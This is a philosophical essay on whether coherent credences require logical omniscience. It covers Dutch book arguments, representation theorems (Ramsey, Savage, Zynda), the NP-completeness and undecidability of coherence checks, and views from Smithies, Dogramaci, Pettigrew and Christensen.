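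Some violations of additivity also involve this error. Suppose Dan regards 75 cents as the fair price of a $1 ticket on "even", whether he is buying or selling. If he sells one at that price, he gains 75 cents when the number is odd and loses 25 cents when it is even. If he buys a ticket on "not even" for 25 cents, the outcomes are the same. These are two descriptions of one bet, so he must also regard 25 cents as the fair price for "not even". If he names 30 cents instead, he makes the same kind of error as Ben.

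This reasoning assumes that Dan buys and sells at the same price. Armendt avoided that definition of a fair price because he thought it assumed too much when additivity was the point in dispute. Someone who would pay at most 25 cents for a ticket on black in Ellsberg's urn might refuse to sell one for less than 40. With the ordinary definition, the objection removes additivity only for propositions like "five" and "six", which leave other possibilities open. Losing additivity there is still serious, because Clara's incoherence is of that kind.

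### How Ramsey obtained credences from preferences

The link between belief and price was no problem for Ramsey, because he defined credences in terms of preferences. As *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains, he measured utilities first, using a proposition that the agent considers as likely to be true as false and that is ethically neutral, meaning she does not care about it in itself.

A coin toss can serve as the ethically neutral proposition. Let a concert have utility 10 and an evening at home utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between a dinner for certain and a toss that decides between the concert and home, the dinner has utility 5. A film she values as much as a toss between the dinner and home has utility 2.5. One can place any outcome on the scale as precisely as one likes by repeating such comparisons.

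The test for a credence of one half assumes that the agent's credences in heads and tails add up to 1, so that if her credence in heads is *x*, her credence in tails is 1 − *x*. If she ranks gambles by expected utility, getting A on heads and B on tails is then worth *x*·u(A) + (1 − *x*)·u(B) to her, and getting B on heads and A on tails is worth *x*·u(B) + (1 − *x*)·u(A). If A and B differ in utility, these amounts are equal only when *x* is one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that Ramsey's definition makes this assumption for every proposition and its negation, so he could not use the definition to prove it to somebody who doubted it.

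Ramsey's proof that credences measured in this way are coherent was an early representation theorem, a result that derives credences and utilities from conditions on preference. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, described Ramsey's version as somewhat incomplete and developed a new theorem that doesn't rely on ethically neutral propositions. Savage published the best-known theorem in 1954. It states that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one probability function *P* that can be combined with a utility function *u* so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

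A representation theorem seems to be what the argument requires. If no probability function fits an agent's preferences, those preferences break at least one of the theorem's axioms. The theorem would also supply the package principle, because expected utilities add up in the way the principle requires.

The theorem does not show that the broken axiom is a rule of logic. In Savage's framework, an option is a function from possible states of the world to consequences. Two descriptions that lead to the same consequences in every state refer to the same function, so they can't have different places in the agent's ranking. The framework therefore cannot represent Ben's two prices, but it can represent Clara's preferences, which the sure-thing principle rules out. Savage's theorem requires an agent to satisfy more than logic, so freedom from implicit logical errors is not enough for coherence.

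### The same preferences with different credences

An agent whose preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms may still not have the credences that his theorem assigns to it. Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) shows that the same preferences also fit credences that break the laws of probability, if a different rule connects credences to choice.

Take an agent called Dora whose degree of belief in each proposition is *b* = 9*P* + 1, where *P* is the ordinary probability. When she values a bet, she subtracts 1 from each *b* before she multiplies it by the utility of the payoff. For a fair die, her figures are these:

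| Proposition | *P* | *b* = 9*P* + 1 | *b* − 1 | Fair price of a $1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five | 1/6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 17 cents |
| Six | 1/6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 17 cents |
| Five or six | 1/3 | 4 | 3 | 33 cents |
| Some number from one to six | 1 | 10 | 9 | $1 |

Dora's degrees of belief break two of the axioms. She believes a logical truth to degree 10, and she believes "five or six" to degree 4, although her degrees of belief in five and in six are 2.5 each and add up to 5. Yet *b* − 1 is always nine times *P*, so she values every option at nine times its expected utility and ranks options exactly as a coherent agent would. Her prices are also coherent. She pays exactly a sixth of a dollar for each separate ticket and a third of a dollar for the joint one, so the two separate tickets cost her as much as the joint ticket. No bookmaker can exploit her, and she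 never values one option in two ways.

Zynda's 1995 dissertation defined degrees of belief through mathematical expectation, which ruled out agents like Dora, who does not rank bets by the expectation of *b*. In 2000 he instead proposed to treat as real only what is common to all the belief functions that fit the same preferences, and he argued that this is at most an ordering of propositions from less to more believed. He combined this with Maher's view that probabilities and utilities are essentially a device for interpreting preferences. On that view, belief and price are necessarily linked, because to have a credence of 1/6 is simply to have preferences that the number fits. The argument from logical error is then about preferences, and it shows little about belief as a separate state of mind.

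In *Arguments for–or against–Probabilism?* (2008), Hájek considered whether *P* and *b* might just be two ways of writing the same credences. He replied, in what he called a "flat-footed" way, that a function that violates additivity is not a probability function, so an agent whose credences it describes does not satisfy probabilism.

Elliott rejects this reply. He holds that credences are real psychological states that help to cause preferences, but he does not think that any particular numbers belong to them. Suppose someone recorded the length of a stick as 10 raised to the power of its length in metres. A two-metre stick would be recorded as 100 and a three-metre stick as 1,000. To find their combined length when laid end to end, she would multiply the numbers and get 100,000, which is correct for five metres on her scale. She would have to rewrite the laws of physics to suit that scale,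 but she would not disagree with anybody about lengths. In Elliott's view, Dora's scale differs from the ordinary one in the same way. It runs from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, and the rule "add the two numbers and subtract 1" replaces ordinary addition, so 2.5 and 2.5 give 2.5 + 2.5 − 1 = 4. Probabilism requires only that some probability function can represent a rational agent's credences, and *P* represents Dora's.

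That seems right about Dora, but it is not enough to defend the link. Elliott's reply covers cases where the numbers and the rule that uses them change form together. He does not extend it to theories that add a further psychological factor. Suppose an agent called Felix has credences that are the square roots of the ordinary probabilities, so his credence is about 0.41 in five, 0.41 in six and 0.58 in "five or six". He is also cautious and squares each credence before he prices a ticket, so his prices are 17, 17 and 33 cents, the same as Dora's.

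Elliott says that, on the usual reading of such theories, Felix differs psychologically from someone who believes to degree *P* and has no special attitude to risk. (On another reading, *P* measures his credence and caution together.) If the usual reading is right, Felix is incoherent but has the preferences of a coherent agent, so he makes no implicit logical error. Something besides his bets, such as how his confidence responds to evidence, must then make it true that his credence in five is 0.41.

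A coherent agent's credence also cannot always be inferred from a price. Anna's fair price of 70 cents for a ticket on rain would fit a credence of only 0.5 if a dollar were worth more than twice as much to her on a wet day, when she needs a taxi, as on a dry one. Elliott concludes in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that choices "radically underdetermine" beliefs and desires. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg similarly argued in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) that representation theorems cannot establish what degrees of belief are or that they ought to be coherent.

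Doubts about the link affect some axioms more than others. Felix breaks additivity, even for a proposition and its negation, but he is certain of logical truths and has no negative credences. Dora breaks the axiom about logical truths as well, though only because of her choice of scale. Both give equal credences to equivalent sentences, because each works from a single probability for both. An agent could give equivalent sentences different credences and still price their tickets equally, but only if its pricing rule also treated the sentences differently and happened to cancel the difference in credence. If its credence was 0.6 in rain and 0.45 in the longer sentence on Ben's second ticket, it would have to raise the second figure by a third whenever it set a price. It is hard to see why an ideal agent would do that unless it already knew that the sentences were equivalent.

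### A norm instead of a definition

In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen replaced the definition of credences in terms of preferences with a norm about which bets a believer should regard as fair. He proposed that a credence of two thirds "sanctions as fair" a bet at two to one. Other things being equal, a believer with that credence ought to regard it as fair to put up $200 against a bookmaker's $100, though she may decline the bet because she dislikes risk or needs the money. Christensen concluded that something is wrong with a set of credences if it sanctions each of several bets and anyone can work out by reasoning alone that those bets together lose money.

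He expected the objection that this connection comes from expected utility theory, which already assumes coherence. He replied that people can see which bets suit a given degree of confidence without knowing how the probabilities of "*p* and *q*" and "*p* or *q*" are related. He did not present this as a conclusive proof.

The M-Phi post *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* argues that no version of the link between credences and bets shows that incoherent credences are irrational. It agrees with Christensen that credences do not guarantee bets. If they only make certain bets very likely, an incoherent person may rarely lose money. Suppose someone has 1,000 incoherent credences, each with an independent 99% chance of leading to the matching bet. The chance that they make all 1,000 bets is about 1 in 23,000. Even if they did, the irrationality might lie in how they responded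 to their credences, just as a man who ate only mud and leaves whenever he fell in love would be irrational for eating them, not for falling in love.

The post's objection to a norm of betting as one's credences sanction is that the norm defeats itself. Suppose Joachim ought to bet as his credences sanction. Then he ought to pay £50 for a £100 ticket on "astrophysicist and activist" and sell a £100 ticket on "astrophysicist" for £40, which loses him at least £10. But if this shows that his credences are irrational, he ought to correct them first and then bet according to the corrected ones. So he never ought to have made those two bets, and the norm that required them was false.

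This objection works only if the norm requires Joachim to bet according to whatever credences he happens to have. The norm could instead forbid the combination of holding a credence of 0.6 and refusing to regard 60 pence as a fair price for a £1 ticket. Joachim can obey that norm by giving up the credence. But he can't keep all his credences, regard the matching prices as fair, and avoid approving a set of bets that is sure to lose. The norm is then not self-defeating, although it leaves open which of the three he should give up.

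The weakest version of the norm is that each credence gives its owner some reason to accept the matching bet, which other reasons may outweigh. In the post's reply, someone believes that a used car is two years old, which is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and that it has done 200,000 miles, which is a reason to sell it for £500. Acting on each reason in turn would lose her £4,500, but there is nothing wrong with her two beliefs. A defender of Christensen could answer that a credence sums up everything the agent takes to bear on the proposition, whereas the car's age is only one consideration among several. That is a good answer for a single ticket, but extending it to a set of tickets still requires the package principle, that what is fair separately is fair together.

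Felix does violate the norm. His credence in five is 0.41, so he ought to regard 41 cents as a fair price for the ticket, but he prices it at 17. This mismatch between price and credence is not a mistake about which descriptions are equivalent. Clara's prices match her credences for every ticket, so she obeys the norm for each bet taken alone. To fault her, Christensen has to move from each bet to the whole set, and a simple agent who follows Schmeidler's rule will not accept that step.

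### Coherent agents who value one thing twice

Hájek also objected to treating the Dutch book as a sign of inconsistency. A sure loss counts against incoherent agents only because the converse theorem shows that coherent agents aren't vulnerable to one. If the real fault is an inconsistent attitude, the matching result would be that coherent agents have no inconsistent attitudes, and Hájek said nobody had shown this.

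Part of the missing result is easy to prove for an agent who values bets by expected value. Two descriptions of the same betting arrangement have the same payoff in every possible case, so an agent with coherent credences assigns them the same expected value.

The proof does not cover everything an agent can value. A patient may be 90% confident that he would survive an operation and 10% confident that he would not, which is coherent. He may still agree to the operation when the surgeon describes it as having a 90% survival rate, and refuse it when she describes it as having a 10% death rate. Zynda claims that an ideal agent free of implicit logical errors would be coherent, but not that a coherent one would be free of such errors, so the patient is not a counterexample. But he does value one option differently under two equivalent descriptions, and correcting his credences would not help,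 because nothing is wrong with them.

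## What logical omniscience demands of an agent

To be sure of never making a mistake like Ben's, an agent would have to recognize every pair of logically equivalent descriptions, no matter how long they are or how different they look. The axioms of probability imply the same requirement for credences, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### From the axioms to the demands

The second axiom requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including Peirce's law. The other demands follow in six steps.

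1. Recall that the credences in A and in "not A" add up to 1.
2. If A is a logical truth, then "not A" has a credence of 0. So does every other logical falsehood.
3. No credence is above 1, because the credence in the negation would then be below 0.
4. Suppose B is a logical consequence of A. Then A and "not B" are incompatible, so the credence in "A or not B" is the credence in A, plus 1, minus the credence in B.
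5. By step 3, that total is at most 1. So the credence in A is no higher than the credence in B.
6. Equivalent sentences are consequences of each other, so step 5 also yields the familiar rule that their credences are equal.

Joachim broke the rule in step 5 when he was more confident that Sarah was an astrophysicist and an activist than that she was an astrophysicist. He could have noticed this in a moment, but the rule applies just as strictly when the consequence is remote. Imagine a mathematician in 1950 who was certain of the axioms of set theory. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from them, so coherence required her to be certain of that too, although nobody proved it until the 1990s. (Whether she was irrational to doubt it is a separate question.)

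When a conclusion depends on several premises, the demand is weaker. An agent's doubt about a claim is 1 minus its credence in that claim. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the agent's doubt about the conclusion can be as large as the sum of its doubts about the premises, but no larger. With five premises at 0.99 each, the agent's credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.95. With a hundred such premises, the minimum falls to 0. For example, in a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, an agent can coherently have a credence of 0.99 in each ticket losing and a credence of 0 in all of them losing.

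### Opinions about everything

Logical omniscience does not require an agent to have an opinion on every proposition. Textbooks often assume the agent does, because they assign probabilities to a set of propositions that contains the negation of each member and the disjunction of any two. An agent with credences in *p* and *q* would then have a credence in every sentence built from them, including sentences too long to read in a lifetime.

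An agent can be coherent without having a credence in every proposition. An incomplete set of credences is coherent if someone could fill the gaps without breaking the axioms. Pettigrew also allows gaps, since he does not require an agent to have a credence in a proposition for every set of possibilities. Someone who has never thought about Peirce's law can therefore lack a credence in it and still be coherent. If she does form one, it must be 1 for her to stay coherent.

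### Hintikka's problem about knowledge

Much of the literature on logical omniscience concerns knowledge. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed a logic in which knowing something means excluding possibilities. Before a person looks out of the window, it may be raining or dry for all she knows. When she sees rain, she excludes the possibilities in which it is dry. She knows whatever is true in all the possibilities that remain.

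If every situation obeys the laws of logic, the agent knows far too much. She knows every logical truth, because it is true in all situations. If she knows *p*, and *q* follows from *p*, she also knows *q*, because *q* is true in every situation she hasn't ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* derives the same result from two rules: the agent knows every theorem, and if she knows both *p* → *q* and *p*, she knows *q*. So if *p* → *q* is a theorem, she knows it by the first rule, and if she also knows *p*, she knows *q* by the second.

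Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, distinguished seven conditions that are called omniscience. Some sound harmless, such as the condition that anyone who knows "*p* and *q*" knows *p* and knows *q*. The strongest is that people know everything that follows from what they know, and it implies the other six.

Hintikka admitted from the start that it was "clearly inadmissible" to infer that someone knows *q* merely because it follows from something he knows, since he may not see the connection. Hintikka's first reply was that his logic describes which statements a person can defend. If someone could show you, by an argument you would accept, that *q* follows from what you say you know, it would be indefensible to keep saying you don't know whether *q* is true.

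Jago thinks this reply fails. Some people would not accept the argument, because it is too long for anyone to follow or because it uses a rule of classical logic that they reject. Hintikka could avoid these cases by requiring only that a proof exists, whether or not the person would accept it. But then calling the statement indefensible just repeats that *q* follows from *p*, and gives no reason to think the logic has anything to do with knowledge.

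Jago rejects another way out, which is to deny that there is a problem because the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion. He answers that mathematicians surely learned something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That seems right, and it counts equally against treating a mathematician in 1950 as if she already had the theorem.

Hintikka changed his approach in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975, reprinted 1989). He called the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken" and gave up the idea he thought lay behind it, that whatever is possible for all a person knows must be logically possible. He suggested that checking a sentence like "everybody admires somebody" is like drawing one person from an urn and then another. In an impossible world the contents of the urn change between draws, but someone who considers only short sequences of draws would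 never notice. The philosopher Ian Hacking had already made a related change to the theory of credences in 1967.

Knowing everything that follows from what one knows is a different demand from having coherent credences. In Hintikka's original logic, someone who knows each of a hundred premises knows everything that follows from them together. In the theory of credence, her small doubts about the premises can accumulate until she has no confidence in the conclusion. Knowing every consequence also doesn't make an agent coherent. Clara could know all the logical relations among "five", "six" and "five or six" and still have credences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 in them.

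### A bet on a digit of π

Savage, who proved the best-known representation theorem, was uneasy about how much the theory requires of an agent. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Suppose Eve can buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the billionth decimal digit of π is 7. Working out the digit would cost her $5 in time and electricity. She has no idea what it is, so she considers 10 cents a fair price. But the digit follows from the definition of π and the axioms of arithmetic. If she is certain of those axioms, her price is incoherent, because the only coherent price is $1 if the digit is 7 and $0 otherwise.

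It still seems sensible of her not to compute the digit. Suppose the market price is also 10 cents. If she knew the digit, she could take the winning side. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is a 7, in which case she would buy the ticket and gain 90 cents, and a nine in ten chance that it is something else, in which case she would sell and gain 10 cents. Her expected gain from knowing is 9 + 9 = 18 cents, which is less than the $5 she would spend to find out.

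But this calculation uses a credence of one tenth, which a coherent agent cannot have. A coherent agent is already certain whether the digit is 7, so it would gain nothing from the computation and should not pay for it. The standard theory therefore cannot represent Eve's decision.

Savage asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" One danger is a regress. Suppose we amend the theory so that Eve should compute the digit only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. She now has to work out the 18 cents, which is easy here but would be harder if she had several methods to choose from and didn't know how long each would take. Comparing the methods takes time too, so she should first ask whether the comparison is worth making, and answering that also takes time. If every calculation needs an earlier one to justify it, she can never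 begin. If she begins without one, the amended theory doesn't explain why it was rational to begin there.

The regress is less of a problem if Eve need not do all these calculations herself. Ordinary decision theory doesn't require her to calculate expected utilities, only to have preferences that fit them. Similarly, an observer could judge that her habit of ignoring the digits of π when the stakes are small serves her well, even if she has never thought about it. This seems to me the natural way to stop the regress, but the observer then evaluates her habits from outside, and may need to know facts about the effort and results of thinking that Eve can't easily find out.

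### How much work a coherence check takes

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted 1988), Hacking pointed out that Savage's difficulty arises whenever a hypothesis follows from the evidence. There is a known algorithm for finding a digit of π, meaning a mechanical procedure that is sure to give the answer, and the only obstacle is the effort of carrying it out. In other cases nobody knows an algorithm, or the decision-maker has no access to one.

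Drawing up a truth table is also an algorithm, but a table for *n* sentence letters has 2ⁿ rows, so 30 letters need just over a billion rows. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would finish that table in about a second. With 60 letters it would need more than 36 years, and with 90 letters nearly three times the age of the universe.

An agent with several credences also has to check that they fit together. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) uses an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson that assigns probabilities of 0.8 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.6 to A → B. These fit together if and only if the rows of the truth table can be given non-negative weights that add up to 1 and produce all three figures.

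| A | B | A → B | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.4 |
| true | false | false | 0.4 |
| false | true | true | −0.1 |
| false | false | true | 0.3 |

The second row is the only one in which A → B is false, so its weight must be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A is true in the first two rows, which must add up to 0.8, so the first row's weight must also be 0.4. B is true in the first and third rows, which must add up to 0.3, so the third row would need a weight of −0.1. Weights can't be negative, so the credences are incoherent. If the credence in A → B were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the weights would be 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and the credences would be coherent.

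Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that this kind of test is NP-complete in general. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of any "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A question in NP is NP-complete if every other question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give us fast methods for all of them. Stephen Cook found the first NP-complete problem in 1971, which is whether any row of a truth table makes a given sentence true (Wikipedia, *Boolean satisfiability problem*).

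The coherence test is in NP because coherent credences always have a short proof of their coherence. If an agent has 50 credences, at most 51 rows need a weight above zero, even if the full table has a billion. Anyone who has those rows and weights can check the sums quickly, but finding the rows and weights may be hard. The test is at least as hard as Cook's problem, the special case where every credence is 1.

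Deciding whether credences are coherent remains NP-complete even when each sentence contains at most two letters, although Cook's problem is easy for such sentences. The proof uses a colouring problem, which we can restate as exam timetabling. Grace knows that a school has three time slots, and she gives each exam a credence of one third for each slot. She is certain that no exam occupies two slots, and that exams with a student in common are never in the same slot. If she is coherent, then every case with a positive weight is a workable timetable. Each exam has exactly one slot in it, because the credences for the three incompatible slots add up to 1, and no student has a clash. Conversely, if there is a workable timetable, we can rotate its slots to get two more and give each of the three a weight of one third, which produces exactly her credences. So although each of her credences looks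 sensible, she is coherent if and only if the school can schedule its exams, which is an NP-complete problem.

These results concern the worst case, and some sets of credences are much easier to check. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for two-letter sentences when the links between letters that share a sentence never form a loop. For example, one sentence may contain *p* and *q* and another *q* and *r*, as long as no sentence contains both *p* and *r*.

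Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method exists for all cases. One does if P, the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, equals NP, but that is still an open problem. Computer scientists used to rely on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a restricted version of Cook's problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*) (Aaronson 2026). This is faster than exponential time but far slower than polynomial time. Even with a million letters, √log *n* is less than four, so the improvement is little practical help to someone who wants to check her credences.

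### Where no algorithm exists

Truth tables always give an answer eventually, but no equivalent method exists for first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is a logical truth. A computer can go through all possible proofs one by one, and it will eventually find a proof if the sentence is a logical truth. If it isn't, the search may go on forever without establishing that no proof exists.

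In its modern form, Turing's argument starts from the fact that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could use it to write another program that applied the test to itself and then did the opposite of what the test predicted. For any program, there is a first-order sentence that is a logical truth exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that decided which first-order sentences are logical truths could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops, so no such algorithm exists.

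A computer can still be coherent if it is dogmatic enough. For example, it could be certain that only one object exists and that every predicate applies to that object. It could then check any first-order sentence against this one-object world and give it a credence of 1 or 0. Its credences would obey the probability axioms, and it would be certain of every logical truth, because logical truths hold in every world. But it would be just as certain that there is no second object, which logic doesn't establish.

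No computer can assign credence 1 to every logical truth and less than 1 to every other sentence. If a computer could calculate such credences exactly, we could decide whether any sentence was a logical truth by checking whether its credence was 1, and Church and Turing proved that impossible. Extra speed and memory would not help. An ideal agent with these credences would have to be able to complete an infinite search through every possible proof of a sentence and find that none works.

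## Whether not knowing a logical truth is an error

Pettigrew describes a first-year student who has just learned to draw truth tables and whose teacher asks her whether Peirce's law is a logical truth. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.8 in it and grows more confident as each row comes out true, from 0.85 to 0.9, 0.95 and finally 1. The second axiom required a credence of 1 from the start, so she is incoherent until she fills in the last row. When her credence was 0.8, she would have sold a bet that was certain to pay a dollar for 80 cents. Yet Pettigrew thinks she is surely not irrational, and it is hard to say what she should have done differently. A classmate who felt certain of the law before drawing the table would have the coherent credence, but only through a lucky guess.

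The student's case raises a problem for the argument from logical error. Zynda inferred an error from an ideal agent's incoherence. The student is not an ideal agent, but she is incoherent even though every step she has taken so far is correct. Perhaps she has made no error and just doesn't yet know a logical truth.

A Dutch book shows that an agent accepted some bets when refusing them would have left her better off in every case. Pettigrew defends the student by arguing that the cases that matter are the agent's personally possible worlds, meaning those she has not yet ruled out. Until the student finishes her truth table, these include some in which Peirce's law is false. If only the actual case counted, everybody who bought a losing lottery ticket would be irrational. Pettigrew also rejects counting every case that could really have come about. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were one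 man, so in none of these cases does a bet on one win while the same bet on the other loses. Someone who had never heard of the change of name would then be irrational to price the bets differently, even though she cannot see from her own limited perspective that her prices will lose her money. Pettigrew rejects counting every logically possible case for the same reason.

### One option or two

The Carmichael and Ture example also raises a problem for the claim that Ben valued one thing twice. That claim assumes that his two tickets were a single option. If they were, because they paid out in the same cases, then a ticket on "Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker" and a ticket on "Ture was a protégé of Ella Baker" are also a single option, since Carmichael and Ture are the same person. Someone who would pay 70 cents for the first and 20 cents for the second has therefore valued one option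 twice, although no amount of reasoning could have told her so. If double valuation is a fault in itself, she shares it with Ben, and the fault is not specifically a logical one.

Suppose instead that her tickets count as two options because she thinks of them as bets on two different men. Then she is not inconsistent, but neither is Ben, since he also thought of his tickets as different. Ramsey's law forbids preferring A to B while preferring B to A. If Ben's tickets are two options, he only prefers one to the other, which breaks no law.

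The argument therefore needs a reason to count Ben's tickets as one option and the Carmichael buyer's as two. Mahtani's definition of incoherence, which counts only losses that occur under every interpretation of the non-logical words, seems to supply one. She imagines a bookmaker who has a list of the agent's credences but understands only the logical words and the structure of each sentence. For all he knows, "All whales are mammals" means that all fish are pencils. The agent is incoherent if he can still design a set of bets that is sure to lose the agent money. By this definition Ben is incoherent and the Carmichael buyer is not, which seems right.

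The test is less reliable in borderline cases. Mahtani raises the problem of someone with a credence of 0.6 that there are at least two things. That sentence contains only logical words, so no reinterpretation can make it false, and anyone who sells a $1 ticket on it for 60 cents loses 40 cents under every interpretation. But logic does not establish that there are at least two things, and a deluded person could coherently doubt it. One repair Mahtani considers is to restrict what the bookmaker may know about the world.

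Some people also pass the test despite a mistake that they, like those who fail, could have found by reflection. Someone who sells a ticket on "Nothing is both red and green all over" for 90 cents passes, because the sentence becomes false if "green" means "round". Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, asks a similar question about arithmetic. If rationality requires certainty about logic, why not about everything else that reasoning alone can settle?

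The test also ignores difficulty, which is a more basic limitation. Mahtani's bookmaker can see every logical relation among the sentences on his list, however remote. An agent who misprices a logical truth with sixty sentence letters fails the test in the same way as Ben, who needed only a four-row truth table. So we can accept that the student's prices are incoherent and the Carmichael buyer's are not, and still wonder why lacking one kind of information should be a fault when lacking the other is not.

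### Omniscience as part of ideal rationality

The philosopher Richard Foley argued in 1993 that if anyone who falls short of logical omniscience falls short of ideal rationality, the same should be true of anyone who doesn't know all the empirical facts, and nobody wants to say that.

Smithies replies that logical ignorance differs from empirical ignorance. If a demon gave you a lifelong hallucination of a table, you would be badly misinformed but could still be perfectly rational. If the demon made contradictions seem true, and you believed them for that reason, it would have damaged your rationality.

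He also uses an example from Christensen's book *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004). Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly bear cub and that people near grizzly cubs are in danger, but she doesn't connect the two facts and so doesn't realize that she is in danger. Cherry knows that grizzly cubs mean danger but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argued that removing every mistake like Kelly's would lead to logical omniscience. Cherry would still not know that Kelly is near a cub.

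To explain the difference, Smithies proposes that experience justifies our empirical beliefs, while the logical facts themselves justify our beliefs about logic. Everyone therefore has a complete justification for being certain of every logical truth, even one that nobody has proved. But having a justification is not enough for a justified belief. Someone who guesses that a theorem is true has the justification but isn't using it, because by guessing she would have come to believe falsehoods just as readily. A proof enables her to use the justification she already had.

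On this account, the student falls short of ideal rationality until she completes her table. By ordinary standards, which allow for human limitations and govern praise and blame, she has done nothing wrong. Smithies holds that both verdicts are correct. A difficulty for his view is that it implies she already has all the justification for Peirce's law that she will ever have before she starts the table. Many people would say that she had no reason to be certain until she completed it.

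### Against requiring omniscience

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, denies that even an ideally rational person must be logically omniscient. He distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". A theory is ideal in the first sense if it leaves out inconvenient complications, which makes the theorist's work easier but is no reason to believe its absurd results. A person is ideal in the second sense if they obey every norm of rationality. Dogramaci sees no reason why such a person would need unlimited memory or speed. "Calculate faster!" is not a norm of rationality, just as nobody is obliged to count the jellybeans in every jar.

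The strongest case for logical omniscience starts from the modest premise that a rational person accepts whatever follows from her beliefs by one simple step. In first-order logic, each consequence of her beliefs follows by a chain of simple steps. So if she misses a consequence, she has failed to take some simple step.

Dogramaci answers with Gilbert Harman's advice not to clutter one's mind. From "birds fly" it follows that birds fly or the moon is made of cheese, but there's no point in believing it. A person may draw the inference but doesn't have to. Dogramaci holds that a person must believe a simple consequence only if they are interested in it or ought to be. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, so her case doesn't support a duty to believe everything that follows from what she knows. He objects similarly to Smithies, who infers that a person must hold a belief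 if they have a justification for it.

The appeal to clutter is a good reply to the demand that people have opinions about every logical truth, but coherence doesn't require them to. Zynda himself distinguished omniscience from infallibility, which requires certainty only of those logical truths on which the agent has some opinion. The student has an opinion about Peirce's law, is interested in it, and may even have named a price for a ticket on it, so avoiding clutter doesn't excuse her for being less than certain of it.

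Another part of Dogramaci's view, which he adapts from Hacking, helps her. It requires a person who has considered a claim to have a credence of 1 in it if she is in a position to know it. She is not in a position to know a remote consequence without a proof, so nobody was required to be certain of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1950. Peirce's law is harder to classify because she knows how to draw the truth table and could do it in a minute. Dogramaci leaves "simple consequence" undefined and relies on a familiar but unanalysed notion of being in a position to know. His norms clearly require certainty once she has finished the table, but it is unclear what they require of her before then.

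### Judging the credences and judging the person

Some of this disagreement disappears if we evaluate a set of credences separately from the person who has them. Armendt, for example, located the flaw in a person's evaluations, not necessarily in the person. Dogramaci cites Miriam Schoenfield's related distinction between what a person's evidence supports and what that person ought to believe.

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, points out that we often call people irrational without implying that they could do better. We call someone with paranoid delusions irrational, for example, and need not blame him for it. If so, credences can be defective even when the person who holds them has done as well as anyone could. The student's prices are inconsistent even though she has not been careless.

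Pettigrew does allow us to criticize people for not knowing a logical truth when they could easily have worked it out. He uses a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, which says that information obtained without using any resources never lowers the expected value of a later decision, as the agent now judges it, provided she will use it properly. Reasoning usually takes time and effort, so the student should finish her table if she expects the answer to be worth more than the time it takes. A logic teacher who has derived the law a hundred times has less excuse than she does, because he could check it with almost no effort. An agent with unlimited reasoning powers could work out any logical truth without effort, so Pettigrew concludes that it should be logically omniscient. It need not know every empirical fact, since finding those out could still take time and resources.

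That seems to rescue Zynda's claim, which is only about ideal agents. The student's excuse was that she had not finished, and an ideal agent always has time to finish. But the agent may have a different reason for doubt.

### Doubting a correct proof

Christensen imagines proving a fairly complicated theorem of logic, T, and checking the proof several times. Suppose a logician called Hana does this. She is extremely confident in the proof, but she has made mistakes before, even when balancing her checkbook. Betting her $300,000 house against a nickel that T is true would be a bad bet unless she thought the chance of a mistake was below about one in six million. It would be reckless for her to trust her own checking that much.

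Let M be the claim that T is false and that Hana came to believe it because of a mistake in her thinking. The argument is as follows.

1. Hana knows she is fallible, so she should have some credence in M, however small.
2. If M is true, T is false. So her credence in "not T" should be at least as high as her credence in M.
3. Her credence in T should therefore be below 1.
4. T is a logical truth, so coherence requires a credence of exactly 1.

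The student was incoherent because she had not done the work. Hana has done it perfectly, but to be coherent she would now have to ignore evidence about herself.

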